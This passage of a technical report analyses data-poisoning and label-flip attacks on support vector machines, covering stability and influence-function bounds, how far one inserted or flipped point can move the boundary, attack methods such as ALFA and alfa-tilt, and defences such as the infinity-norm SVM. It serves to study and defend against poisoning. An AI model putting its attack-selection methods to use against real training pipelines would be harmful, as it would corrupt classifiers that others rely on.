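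More realistic assumptions tighten the limits only a little. If the poisoned image is as long a vector as an ordinary digit, the possible change in a typical test image's score is 9 × 9 = 81. If the clean classifier gives the poisoned image a signed score of −2, its loss is 3, and the second limit allows w to move by √3, which changes the score of a typical test image by up to 16. Few if any test digits will have scores that far from zero. The theory therefore permits the error to rise from 2–5% to 15–20%, or much higher.

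The first limit protects a typical test image with a score of 1 against every possible poisoned image only if C is below 1/252, or about 0.004. With λ = 0.01, that takes more than 25,000 training images. The limit is a worst case over every possible clean training set, including ones that don't constrain the relevant directions at all, and it ignores any resistance from the clean points. It can rule out an attack, but here it doesn't, so the outcome depends on the data.

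### Stability

Learning theorists knew the limit before anyone applied it to poisoning. In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) showed that a classifier's error on its training data is a fair guide to its error on new data when no single training example matters much. They say that a learning algorithm has uniform stability β if removing any one example from any training set changes the loss on any input by at most β.

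For an SVM without a bias term, they prove that β is at most κ²/(2λn), where κ is the greatest length an input can have. They write the penalty as λ‖w‖² without the factor ½, so their λ is half the λ used here, and the bound in this report's notation is Cκ². This is the limit C‖x_c‖‖x‖ with both lengths at their maximum. Their proof also uses the convexity of the loss and the curvature of the penalty. They note that whether the bias b can be included is an open question.

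The result applies to poisoning because adding a point and removing it compare the same two training sets. The word "any" in the definition is essential. Bousquet and Elisseeff also define weaker kinds of stability that average over randomly drawn training sets, and an average is a poor guide to the effect of a point that an adversary has chosen. For example, the k-nearest-neighbour classifier assigns an input to a class by a vote among the k training points closest to it. Removing one training point changes its prediction on a random input with a probability of at most k/n, but its uniform stability, measured on the share of the vote, is no better than the trivial value that holds for every classifier.

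Their work also shows why a limit on w does not directly limit errors. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, β can only be 0 or 1. Unless the algorithm always returns the same classifier, removing one point from some training set will flip some prediction, changing the loss on that input by 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this problem by using a loss that falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the signed score rises from 0 to some positive value γ. The condition on |w₀·x| above serves the same purpose by separating test inputs that are too close to the boundary from those that are safe.

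An algorithm that only minimises its training error is not stable in this sense. According to Bousquet and Elisseeff, a stable algorithm must allow a significant number of training errors to get a simpler classifier. The soft-margin SVM with a small C allows such errors, while the hard-margin SVM allows none, which fits their behaviour in the example.

### Sensitivity in private learning

The same quantity appears in differential privacy, a mathematical standard for publishing results without revealing much about any individual in the data. A common method is to train the classifier as usual and then add random noise to its weights. The noise must be large enough to hide the effect of any single training example, so its size depends on the largest effect one example can have, which is called the learner's sensitivity.

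Researchers in private learning usually consider replacing one example with another. A replacement is a removal followed by an insertion, so the limit on the movement of w doubles to 2Cκ. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009), by Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, bounds the sensitivity by 2/(nΛ) for regularised learners with smooth losses, where Λ is the strength of regularisation. For inputs of length 1 or less, this bound equals 2C. *Stability Enhanced Privacy and Applications in Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) connects the two fields by deriving sensitivity from uniform stability, and confirms that stronger regularisation makes the weights less sensitive.

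For the SVM itself, the 2014 chapter by Biggio and colleagues gives a limit of 4Cκ√F on the sum of the absolute changes in the weights, where F is the number of features. The factor √F comes from measuring the change this way. The proof above would give half their limit. Biggio and colleagues point out that C usually shrinks like 1/n, so the noise can become smaller as the training set grows.

For the digit task with C = 1, the formula gives 4 × 28 × √784 = 3,136. At a privacy setting of 1, the privacy method would add noise of about that size to every pixel weight, making the classifier useless, since its margin is at a score of 1. Privacy and poisoning both depend on how much one example can change the classifier. With 100 images and C = 1, the theory cannot rule out that a single example determines the classifier, so it provides no useful way to hide an honest example or limit the effect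 of a malicious one.

### Influence functions and bounded kernels

Statisticians had studied the effect of single bad observations long before machine-learning researchers did. Their standard tool is the influence function, which Frank Hampel introduced. It imagines that a tiny share ε of the data moves to a single point z and measures how fast the result changes:

IF(z) = lim (T((1−ε)P + εΔ_z) − T(P)) / ε, as ε goes to 0

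Here P is the distribution of the data, Δ_z is the distribution with all its probability at z, and T is the method that turns a distribution into a classifier. Hampel's school calls a method robust if its influence function is bounded, meaning that no choice of z can make the effect arbitrarily large. The sensitivity curve, the version for a finite data set, is n times the change in the result when one adds z as the nth observation.

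Christmann and Steinwart (2007), in *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization*, work out the influence function for kernel methods that predict a number instead of a class. Only one term depends on the added point z = (x, y). In the notation used here, it is

−L′(y, f(x)) · S⁻¹Φ(x)

L′ is the slope of the loss at that point, and Φ(x) is the point's position in the feature space. S is the curvature of the whole objective, which is λ from the penalty plus any curvature the data add. Where the data add none, S is just λ, and dividing by it gives a large effect. One point among n has a weight of about 1/n, so for a loss with slope 1 its effect in such a direction is about Φ(x)/(λn), or C·Φ(x), as in the worked example. The effect is smaller in directions where the clean data add curvature, because S is larger there.

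The formula also shows that to keep the influence bounded, both the slope of the loss and the length of Φ(x) must be bounded. The slope is bounded for the logistic and hinge losses but not for the squared error. The length of Φ(x) is bounded under the RBF kernel but not under linear and polynomial kernels.

Christmann and Steinwart illustrated this with 101 points scattered around a straight line, with x between −5 and 5. They added up to three points at x = 100 and y = 0, far from the line. These points greatly changed the predictions of the linear kernel, while those of the RBF kernel remained stable.

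The corresponding result for classifiers is older. *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2004) examines SVMs, kernel logistic regression and AdaBoost's loss, among others. *Bouligand Derivatives and Robustness of Support Vector Machines for Regression* (Christmann and Van Messem, 2008) summarises the result as showing that the influence function is bounded if the kernel is bounded and continuous and the loss is smooth, with bounded first and second derivatives. The hinge loss has a kink, so it violates the smoothness condition. The 2008 paper extends the theory to losses with kinks by using a more general kind of derivative, but it does so for regression.

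The three-line proof uses no derivatives and applies directly to the hinge loss. Under the RBF kernel, ‖Φ(x_c)‖ is 1, so one added point moves the classifier by at most C in the feature space. Test inputs also have length 1 there, so no score changes by more than C. For an SVM with no free bias and C = 1, a test input with a score above 1 in absolute value therefore keeps its class whichever point the adversary adds. The comparable figure for a linear SVM on typical digits was 252.

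The guarantee requires no assumptions about the data, because its conditions concern only the kernel and the loss. *Quantitative Robustness of Localized Support Vector Machines* (2019), which extends the theory to SVMs trained separately on different regions of the input space, notes that one can check all of these conditions without knowing the data's distribution.

But a bounded influence can still be large. The limit on the sensitivity curve in the 2007 paper is proportional to 1/λ, so it is very high when regularisation is weak. With C = 100, a score can change by at most 100. In practice, people reduce λ as they collect more data so that the classifier can learn finer detail. Christmann and Steinwart prove that their regression methods converge to the best possible predictions if λ falls slowly enough. For losses with a limited slope, λ²n has to keep growing, which means that λn grows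 too and C goes to zero. A learner that follows such a schedule can therefore learn finer detail while becoming less dependent on any single point.

A bounded kernel still leaves predictions vulnerable in regions with no clean training points. Under an RBF kernel, each training point's influence fades with distance, so an SVM without a bias term gives scores close to zero far from the clean points. One poisoned point there can determine the class of everything around it. Christmann and Steinwart warn that, for this reason, one cannot generally hope for robust predictions in such regions. This has little effect on the overall error if test inputs rarely fall there, but it could matter to an adversary who cares about one particular input. Bounding the effect of a point's position also does little against an adversary who flips many labels, because those points are already in ordinary positions.

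### Small shifts of existing points

Another well-known theorem appears to promise more. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that regularisation is the same thing as protection against a certain kind of disturbance. Suppose that the recorded training points are not quite where they should be, and that the distances by which they are off add up to at most c. Somebody who wants the lowest total hinge loss in the worst case should then minimise

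c‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i))

This is an SVM with the penalty c‖w‖ in place of ½‖w‖². The two versions have the same solution w when c = ‖w‖/C, which follows from comparing the slopes of the penalties.

The theorem requires training data that no flat boundary can separate, so that every linear classifier gets at least one point wrong. Shifting that point by a distance c in the worst direction raises its hinge loss by c‖w‖. Spreading the same total distance over several points can't raise the total loss by more, because no point's hinge loss rises by more than ‖w‖ per unit of distance. This equivalence is exact because the hinge loss has a constant slope for misclassified points, which also lets those points keep influencing the boundary however far they are on the wrong side.

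The total c is small per point. For a solution with ‖w‖ = 1 and C = 1, c is 1, so the average shift across 100 points is 0.01. In general the average is λ‖w‖, whatever the size of the training set. But the adversary may use all of c on a single point, and with 10,000 points and C = 0.01, that point could move by 100.

Even so, the theorem does not cover the attack of 2012. It lets the training points shift but keeps their number and labels fixed, whereas the attack added a 101st point to the original 100. With 100 images in 784 dimensions, the clean data are also almost certainly separable, in which case c‖w‖ is only an upper limit on the extra loss. Most importantly, the theorem concerns the hinge loss on the true positions of the training points and does not limit how far w moves. In the worked example, w turned by 45° while the hinge loss on all the clean training points stayed at zero.

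Xu and colleagues distinguish their approach from stability and influence functions, which measure how a given algorithm reacts to a changed data set. Their theorem comes from robust optimisation, which starts with a list of disturbances and constructs an algorithm to withstand them. When the disturbances are small shifts of correctly labelled points, the resulting algorithm is an SVM. These disturbances do not include an adversary inserting a point with a false label.

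## Does relying on few support vectors make a classifier more fragile?

Reserve points have zero weight, so the boundary of an SVM trained on thousands of examples may depend on only a few dozen of them. *Infinity-norm Support Vector Machines against Adversarial Label Contamination* (Demontis, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a security risk when an attacker can change labels, and proposes spreading the weight over more points. But an attacker can also delete or insert points, and the number of support vectors does not matter equally for all three kinds of attack.

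### Deletion, insertion and label flips

The earlier six-point example shows the difference. It has positive points at 3, 1 and 0.2 and negative points at −3, −1 and 0.4. With C = 1, the SVM is f(x) = x. The table shows the effect of a single change to the training set.

| Change | New classifier | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the positive reserve point at 3 | f(x) = x | 0 |
| Delete the positive margin support vector at 1 | f(x) = 0.5x − 0.5 | 1 |
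| Insert a positive point at 2 | f(x) = x | 0 |
| Insert a negative point at 3 | f(x) = 0.5x − 0.5 | 1 |
| Flip the label of the reserve point at 3 | f(x) = −1 | none, every input is negative |

Deleting a reserve point changes nothing because the old solution still meets every condition for a minimum. An attacker could even delete all the reserve points at once without effect. (This assumes that C stays the same. With a fixed λ, C rises slightly and the boundary may move a little.)

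This property limits the leave-one-out error, which is the share of mistakes when each training point is left out of training in turn and used as a test. A reserve point is still classified correctly when it is left out, so only leaving out a support vector can cause a mistake. The leave-one-out error is therefore at most the number of support vectors divided by n. With 50 support vectors among 1,000 points, it is at most 5%. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020) explain in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* that arguments of this kind also limit the error on new data. However, these arguments apply to honest data and don't cover a point that an adversary adds.

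Deleting a support vector can move the boundary, but its weight α_i limits how far. In an SVM without a free bias, deleting point i moves w by at most α_i‖x_i‖. At the old solution, the slope of point i's loss cancelled the slope of the rest of the objective, so deleting the point leaves a slope of size α_i‖x_i‖ there. The penalty ½‖w‖² makes the slope at any position at least as large as the distance to the minimum, so the new minimum is at most α_i‖x_i‖ away.

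An inserted point can change the classifier only if it violates the margin, meaning that its signed score under the clean classifier is below 1. Otherwise the old solution still holds, with a weight of 0 for the new point. Even a point that violates the margin may not change the classifier, since margin support vectors can sometimes adjust their weights to cancel its effect. By the same slope argument, w moves by at most α_c‖x_c‖, where α_c is the new point's final weight, and this is never more than the limit C‖x_c‖ from the previous section.

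These limits don't depend on the number of clean support vectors, and having many of them doesn't protect a classifier. In the earlier example with 100 clean points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), all the clean points lie on the margin. Their weights add up to 1, and a valid solution divides this evenly, giving each point 0.01. Yet with C = 1, a poisoned point at (0, 1) receives a weight of 1, as much as the 100 clean points together, and turns the boundary by 45°.

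Flipping a label is equivalent to deleting a point and reinserting it with the wrong label. Under the clean classifier, the flip changes the point's signed score from s to −s, so a reserve point with a score of 3 goes from a hinge loss of 0 to a loss of 4. After retraining, the flipped point is always a support vector. If its weight were 0, retraining would give the same classifier as deleting the point, which for a reserve point is the clean classifier. But the clean classifier gives the flipped point a score of −3, and a point with that score must have weight C, not 0.

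The flip in the table does so much damage because the training set is tiny. The flip leaves two positive points against four negative ones, and the free bias shifts to favor the majority. In general, if there is no free bias, flipping a reserve point moves w by at most C‖x‖. For an error support vector the limit is 2C‖x‖, because the flip removes the point's old pull and can add an equal one in the opposite direction. Error support vectors still aren't necessarily the best targets, because many lie close to the boundary, where a wrong label causes only a small loss, and some already have a wrong label, which a flip would correct.

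### How much weight each point carries

For a hard-margin SVM, the total weight depends only on the width of the margin. Each support vector satisfies y_i(w·x_i + b) = 1. Multiplying this by α_i and adding up over the training set gives

Σ α_i = w·Σ α_i y_i x_i + b Σ α_i y_i = ‖w‖²

because the first sum on the right is w and the second is zero. Since the margin γ is 1/‖w‖, this means that Σ α_i = 1/γ².

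With γ = 0.5 the total is 4, which averages 1.33 each for three support vectors and 0.1 each for forty. By the limit for deletions, removing one of the three could move w by up to 1.33 times the point's length, compared with 0.1 times for one of the forty. So relying on few support vectors concentrates influence and makes the classifier more sensitive to losing one of them.

An inserted point can add weight beyond this total. The hard-margin SVM has no cap on weights, so a new point gets whatever weight is needed to fit its label. In the bias-free example of the previous section, the poisoned point at (0, 0.01) that produced a tilt of 100 had a weight of 10,000, while the weights of the clean points added up to 1.

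The soft-margin version of the identity includes the training loss:

Σ α_i = ‖w‖² + C × (total hinge loss)

In the six-point example, the weights 0.6, 1, 1 and 0.6 sum to 3.2, which equals ‖w‖² (1) plus the total hinge loss (2.2). Since no weight exceeds C, the number of support vectors is at least ‖w‖²/C plus the total hinge loss. An SVM can therefore have many support vectors because C is low, or because the classes overlap and the loss is high. Only a low C limits what a poisoned point can do, and the number of support vectors is not enough to tell which cause is present.

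### Lowering C until every weight is equal

As C falls, more training points reach the cap. Eventually no point has a signed score above 1, every weight equals C, and

w = C Σ y_i x_i

Without a free bias, this happens by the time C falls to 1/(nκ²), where κ is the length of the longest input. Then ‖w‖ is at most Cnκ = 1/κ, so no score can exceed 1. In terms of λ, the condition is λ ≥ κ², which is λ ≥ 1 for an RBF kernel.

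If the classes are the same size, w points from the mean of the negative examples to the mean of the positive ones. With a kernel, the classifier compares an input's average similarity to the positive examples with its average similarity to the negative ones. *An Average Classification Algorithm* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) studies this "mean classifier" and shows that it is the solution of a highly regularised SVM.

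In the example with 100 clean points, lowering C from 1 to 0.01 reduces the turn caused by the poisoned point at (0, 1) from 45° to 0.6°. All the clean points lie on the margin in both cases, so the improvement comes from the lower cap on each point's weight, not from a larger number of support vectors. An attacker who moves the point to (0, 10) turns the classifier by 5.7°. Equal weights do not limit how far a point can lie from the origin, however, and a point at (0, 100) would turn the mean classifier by 45° as well.

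Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that the mean classifier resists limited poisoning when inputs have length 1 or less, as all inputs do under an RBF kernel. If an adversary replaces a share σ of the data distribution with anything, the mean vector moves by at most 2σ, so no score changes by more than 2σ. The error rate on clean data stays the same if every correctly classified input has a signed score above 2σ. If those scores are all at least 0.1, the classifier tolerates any contamination below 5%. With one poisoned point among 101, the guarantee requires scores above about 0.02.

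That may be harder than it sounds, because these scores are averages over the whole training set. With a narrow RBF kernel, an input resembles only a few training points, so its score can be close to zero even when its class is obvious.

In theory, random label flips don't change the mean classifier's predictions if every label has the same probability σ of being wrong and σ is below one half. The flips multiply the mean vector by 1 − 2σ, which shortens it but keeps its direction. This result is about the whole data distribution. In a small sample, the wrong labels don't cancel out exactly, and an adversary can choose the labels so that they don't cancel.

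### Why using every point is not enough

The least-squares SVM also uses the whole training set. It replaces the hinge loss with the squared error, so with a price of C/2 per squared error, the weight of a point with signed score m is

α = C(1 − m)

Every point whose score isn't exactly 1 gets some weight. A point with a score of 3 has a weight of −2C, so it pulls the score back down. A point with a score of −9 has a weight of 10C, whereas the ordinary SVM would cap the weight at C.

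The table compares three classifiers after an attacker adds one positive point at (−50, 0.7) to the 100 clean points. None has a free bias. The test inputs follow the same distribution as in the earlier example.

| Classifier | Weight of the poisoned point | Average weight of a clean point | Turn of the boundary | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, C = 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 35° | 7.7% |
| Least-squares SVM, C = 1 | 1.92 | 0.96 | 88° | 48.9% |
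| Mean classifier | same as the others | same as the others | 0.8° | practically zero |

In the least-squares SVM, the poisoned point pulls the first entry of w to the left with a force of 1.92 × 50 = 96, which almost cancels the pull of the clean points. The first entry drops to 0.04, much smaller than the second entry, which is 1.35. In the ordinary SVM, the poisoned point can pull with a force of at most 50. The weights on the clean points increase enough to offset this pull and keep the first entry at 1.

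This position makes the difference between the classifiers easy to see, but it is not the worst one for the ordinary SVM. With the poisoned point at (−8, 3) instead, the ordinary SVM's boundary turns by 72° and the least-squares SVM's by 70°. The example still shows that one point can overwhelm the rest even when a learner uses all the data.

Strong regularisation removes much of the difference. When C is very small, all scores are close to 0, so every weight in the least-squares SVM is close to C, which again makes it nearly the mean classifier.

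### Which labels do the most harm?

If reliance on support vectors were the main weakness, an attacker should flip their labels first. The experiments mostly point the other way.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, compared four ways of choosing which labels to flip on ten public data sets: at random, starting with the points nearest the boundary, starting with the furthest points, and by an optimisation method called ALFA. ALFA selects flips that have a high loss under the clean classifier but a low loss after retraining, so that the SVM adapts to the false labels. For each method, they recorded the share of labels they had to flip before the test error reached 50%, which is as bad as guessing. The table gives the average share over the ten data sets for 200 training points.

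| Labels flipped | Linear kernel | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest the boundary first | 71% | 63% |
| At random | 42% | 27% |
| Furthest from the boundary first | 28% | 17% |
| Chosen by ALFA | 27% | 11% |

The points nearest the boundary are mostly support vectors, and flipping their labels first did less harm than flipping labels at random. The order of the methods is clear, although the percentages for the RBF kernel may exaggerate its weakness, since the clean error on some data sets was already above 35%, judging by the plots.

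In a 2015 study, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues built a preference for reserve points into a method called alfa-tilt. They preferred these points because they considered them more likely to become support vectors after a flip and so force the boundary to move. Alfa-tilt gives each training point a value of α/C, which is 0 for reserve points and 1 for error support vectors. It then subtracts a tenth of the point's normalised score under the clean SVM and a tenth of its score under a randomly drawn hyperplane, and flips the labels with the lowest totals. The random hyperplane makes flips in the two classes combine to rotate the boundary. The method repeats this with many random hyperplanes and keeps the flips that turn the boundary furthest.

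They tested this and three other optimised attacks on artificial data with 200 training and 800 test points. On two classes separated by a parabola, flipping 20 labels raised the error of an RBF SVM with C = 1 from 2.5% to 21.75%. The most damaging attack built groups of flips by trial and error and kept the groups that worked well together.

Xiao and colleagues remark that this "somehow contradicts" the advice to use bounded kernels such as the RBF kernel. But the result is consistent with the underlying mathematics. With C = 1 and no free bias, the limit for a bounded kernel still allows twenty flipped reserve points to change a score by up to 20, far more than needed to change a prediction.

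On five real data sets with 500 training points each, the optimised attacks brought the error close to 50% by flipping 20% of the labels, while simpler methods barely reached 30%. Flipping the furthest points first worked fairly well against linear SVMs but poorly against RBF ones, although in the 2012 experiments it had beaten random flipping with both kernels. A good attack therefore has to find labels whose effects reinforce one another, rather than simply take the reserve points in order of distance.

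Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, take the opposite view. They argue that the points with the largest α are the most critical, and that flipped labels far from the boundary are easy to recognise. Their defence repeatedly flips some of the labels with the highest α during training so that the SVM learns to tolerate false labels. It improved accuracy in most of their tests with many false labels. But they did not compare the damage from flipping support vectors with that from flipping reserve points, and in one of their main tests they even created the poisoned data by flipping points far from the boundary of a linear classifier. The weight α measures how much a classifier depends on a point, which matters for deletion, but not how much harm the same point would do with the opposite label.

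### Two attempts to spread the weight

In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) proposed a correction to the kernel matrix, the table of similarities between all pairs of training points. The method assumes that each label is flipped independently with the same probability μ, and trains the SVM on the average over all possible flips. In the dual problem, the entry for points i and j is y_i y_j k(x_i, x_j). Averaging multiplies every entry for two different points by (1 − 2μ)² and leaves the diagonal entries unchanged, since a label multiplied by itself is always 1.

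The diagonal entries multiply the squares of the weights. As μ grows, these entries matter more relative to the others, so large weights are penalized more heavily and the solution spreads the weight over more points. At μ = 0.5, all the other entries are zero. With an RBF kernel and classes of equal size, every point then gets the same weight, which gives the mean classifier again.

The infinity-norm SVM of Demontis and colleagues changes the penalty instead. Its score is g(x) = Σ α_i k(x, x_i) + b, where the α_i now include the sign of the label, and it minimises

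max |α_i| + C Σ max(0, 1 − y_i g(x_i))

The penalty on the weights depends only on the largest one. A smaller weight can grow until it equals the largest without increasing the penalty, so the solution tends to have many weights of the same size. C still sets how heavily training errors are penalized, but it no longer limits the size of a weight.

The argument for this penalty comes from the theorem by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor on regularisation and small shifts of the training data. Demontis and colleagues reason that an attacker who can flip only a few labels causes a sparse disturbance, and they use the theorem to choose the infinity norm for that case. This is more an analogy than a proof, because the theorem doesn't cover changes to the labels.

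Their two-dimensional test used 60 training points and 40 test points from two Gaussian clouds. The alfa-tilt attack flipped 18 of the 60 labels.

| Classifier | Clean test error | Test error after 18 flips |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 3% | 60% |
| SVM with kernel correction | 5% | 48% |
| Least-squares SVM | 3% | 38% |
| Infinity-norm SVM | 3% | 15% |

The test set was one small sample of 40 points, so an error of 15% means 6 mistakes and an error of 60% means 24. The ordinary and corrected SVMs also used C = 1, while the least-squares and infinity-norm SVMs used C = 0.01. Equal values would not have made the comparison fair either, because C has a somewhat different meaning in each method. But the stronger regularisation from the lower C probably explains part of the result, and could explain why the least-squares SVM did better than the ordinary one despite having no cap on its weights.

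Demontis and colleagues also used six public data sets. They split each one at random five times into 60% training and 40% test data, flipped up to half of the labels, and varied C from 0.001 to 100. The least-squares and infinity-norm SVMs were the most secure, and both did best when C was low. On a collection of about 12,000 malicious and 5,000 harmless PDF files, represented by counts of 736 JavaScript functions, the infinity-norm SVM had the highest accuracy under the alfa-tilt attack. These results make a reasonable case for the method, but the attack was designed for ordinary SVMs. An attacker who knew about the new penalty might flip different labels, and the paper reports no attack designed against it.

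The kernel correction has not done well in later tests. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert adapted ALFA to attack it and found that the correction resisted random label errors but "still greatly suffers" from those chosen by an attacker, though they gave no figures. Bal and colleagues compared it with an ordinary RBF SVM on artificial data shaped like two half-moons, with C = 10. They set the correction's noise parameter to match the share of false labels. The table shows the accuracy at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

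| Flipped labels | Ordinary SVM | With kernel correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.8% | 94.0% |
| 5% | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 86.8% |
| 15% | 82.3% | 82.9% |
| 20% | 77.1% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 71.7% | 69.3% |

The correction was better than the ordinary SVM at only one of the six levels of poisoning, and by less than a percentage point. On film reviews, it was slightly worse at every level, for example 85.2% against 85.8% with 40% of the labels flipped. The problem may be its main assumption, that labels are flipped independently and with equal probability. An adversary does not flip them that way, and spreading the weight a little more evenly does not help much when a quarter of the labels all push the classifier in the same direction.

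### When every training point is a support vector

In many dimensions, even an ordinary hard-margin SVM no longer relies on few support vectors. Hsu and colleagues quote a formula for inputs with independent, normally distributed features of equal variance. If the number of points n is much larger than the number of dimensions d, the share of support vectors is about 0.95 × d/n, or about 1% for 10,000 points in 100 dimensions. With ten times as many dimensions as points, the corresponding formula gives more than 99%.

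With still more dimensions, every training point becomes a support vector, which researchers call support-vector proliferation. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, prove that this requires the number of dimensions, d, to grow faster than the number of points, n. For normally distributed features, they find a sharp transition at about d = 2n ln n, or about 920 dimensions for 100 points and 184,000 for 10,000 points. The 784 pixels of a digit image are not independent, so their effective dimension is much lower than 784, and a hard-margin SVM trained on 100 such images would probably still have some points that are not support vectors.

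When all the points lie on the margin, w is the shortest vector that gives every training point a score of exactly +1 or −1. Least squares without regularisation produces the same vector, so the support vector machine, known for ignoring most of its data, becomes the same classifier as a method that uses all of it. The leave-one-out limit on error is then 100%, which is uninformative, but according to Hsu and colleagues the classifier can still make few errors on new data.

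Their paper deals with clean data, but its setting can be used to test whether relying on few support vectors makes a classifier fragile. When the number of dimensions d is very large, random inputs have a length of about √d and are nearly at right angles to one another. Each clean point then gets a weight of about 1/d, so the hard-margin SVM is close to the mean classifier. Adding one mislabelled point of ordinary length to 100 clean points turns the weight vector w by only about 6°.

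An adversary can turn w further with a shorter point. A poisoned point at right angles to the clean ones and a tenth as long needs a weight of 100/d to reach the margin, as much as the 100 clean points have in total. It turns w by 45°, even though the clean classifier relied on all its training data almost equally. Capping the weights at C = 1/d would leave the clean classifier practically unchanged and reduce the turn to about 0.6°.

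## For which data does an SVM withstand poisoning?

The same share of poisoned points can ruin a classifier on one data set and barely affect it on another, as Koh, Steinhardt and Liang found with a spam filter and a digit classifier. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), Suya, Zhang and colleagues looked for the properties of the data that explain such differences. They ran four of the strongest known attacks against linear SVMs on seven data sets, at a poisoning rate of 3%. The four attacks usually did about equally well on a given data set, which suggests that the differences come from the data rather than the choice of attack.

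### Separation, spread and the size of the feasible set

Suya and colleagues identify three factors. They measure all three along w, the weight vector of the SVM trained on clean data:

- The separation is the distance between the average of w·x over the positive examples and its average over the negative ones.
- The spread is the standard deviation of w·x within the classes.
- The size is the difference between the largest and the smallest value of w·x in the feasible set.

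Doubling w doubles the separation, spread and size without changing any prediction, so only their ratios can be compared between data sets. A high ratio of separation to spread means the classes form two tight clusters far apart. A high ratio of separation to size means the adversary cannot place a point much further out than the clusters.

The table gives the strongest attack's result on each data set. Adult contains census records, Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, and Enron contains genuine and spam e-mails. The filtered version of Enron omits the 3% of points nearest the clean boundary.

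| Data set | Clean error | Added by poisoning (points) | Separation / spread | Separation / size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

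On the Enron data, an adversary can choose poisoning points from a range about 100 times as wide as the distance between the classes. For MNIST 1s and 7s, the range is only about four times that distance. Neither the size of this range nor the separation of the classes is enough on its own to predict how much poisoning harms an SVM. Poisoning does more harm on Dogfish than on MNIST 4–9, even though the Dogfish classes are better separated, probably because the adversary has a larger range to choose from.

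An SVM's error on clean data is a poor predictor of how much poisoning will raise it. The SVM makes almost no mistakes on the clean, filtered Enron data, yet poisoning adds 33 percentage points of error. On Adult, it misclassifies more than a fifth of the examples before poisoning, which adds only about three points.

Adult also shows a weakness in the measurements. Suya and colleagues calculated the ratios from correctly classified test points only, because on Adult the ratios for the whole test set didn't match the added error. They reason sensibly that the added error comes from points that were classified correctly before the poisoning. Still, leaving out a fifth of the data makes the classes look better separated than they are.

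The evidence is a correlation across seven data sets, two of which are nearly the same. Suya and colleagues acknowledge this but suspect that the factors cause the differences. In a preliminary test on 1s and 7s, they changed one factor gradually while holding the other fixed, and the damage changed gradually too. They also trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from neural networks of varying quality. Better features reduced the damage, and the added error had a correlation of −0.98 with each ratio. But better features improved both ratios together, so this test can't separate their effects.

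A defence that removes suspicious points should help by shrinking the feasible set. On Enron, Suya and colleagues combined two filters that discard training points too far from the centre of their class. Poisoning raised the error from 2.9% to 34.8% without the filters and from 3.2% to 28.8% with them. The filters made the feasible set roughly ten times smaller relative to the separation, raising the ratio of separation to size from 0.01 to 0.11, while the ratio of separation to spread stayed at 1.18. The added error fell by only a fifth, evidently because an adversary doesn't need extreme points when the classes are poorly separated.

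The main difference between these results and the 2012 attack, in which one point did so much damage, is that Biggio and colleagues trained on only 100 images, too few to constrain the classifier in many directions. Suya and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for using such small samples. Their theory concerns the distribution that the data come from, and they prove that an optimal attack on a finite sample approaches the optimal attack on the distribution as the sample grows. A small sample from a data set they call "robust" can therefore still be vulnerable to poisoning.

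### An upper limit on the damage

The three factors also appear in a bound on the error under any attack. For the hinge loss and a poisoning rate ε, it is

error after poisoning ≤ clean loss + ε × (1 + size)

where the clean loss is the average loss of the clean classifier on clean data. The proof has three steps:

1. A misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the poisoned classifier's error is at most its average loss on clean data, and that is at most its total loss on clean and poisoned data together.
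2. Training minimises this total, so the clean classifier's total is at least as high.
3. Under the clean classifier, a poisoned point has a loss of at most 1 + size, provided that the boundary passes through the feasible set.

Well-separated classes with little spread make the first term small, and a small feasible set limits the second. But the bound is loose. Suppose the average scores of the two classes are 2 and −2, so the separation is 4. The ratio for 1s and 7s then implies a size of about 17, and at ε = 0.03 the second term alone is 0.55. The bound would therefore allow an error above 55%, while the best attack reached 3.6%. For Enron, the same calculation gives a bound above 1, which no error rate can exceed anyway. Suya and colleagues point out that their factors cannot predict how much error an optimal attack would add.

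### An exact answer in one dimension

For a much simpler problem, Suya and colleagues work out the optimal attack exactly. The inputs are single numbers. The two classes are the same size and follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ. The learner minimises the hinge loss of f(x) = wx + b with no penalty, and w can only be 1 or −1. The adversary may insert points anywhere between −u and u. The best attack uses only positive points at −u and negative points at u, which are as far out as possible on the wrong side.

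If the class means are 2 and −2 and σ = 1, the clean boundary is at 0 and the error is 2.28%. Positive points that an adversary inserts at −u pull the bias b upwards, each with the same force however large u is. Clean points inside the margin pull it back. At a 3% poisoning rate, the forces balance at b = 0.124, where negative points that violate the margin make up 9.5% of the clean data and positive ones make up 6.5%, a difference equal to the poisoning rate. The boundary has then moved by 0.124, and the error has risen to 2.36%.

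The adversary can do far more damage by getting the learner to choose w = −1. With the correct orientation, the average clean loss is 0.083. With the reversed orientation it is 3.000, but the poisoned points then have no loss, whereas the correct orientation gives each of them a loss of 1 + u if half of them are of each kind. The learner reverses when

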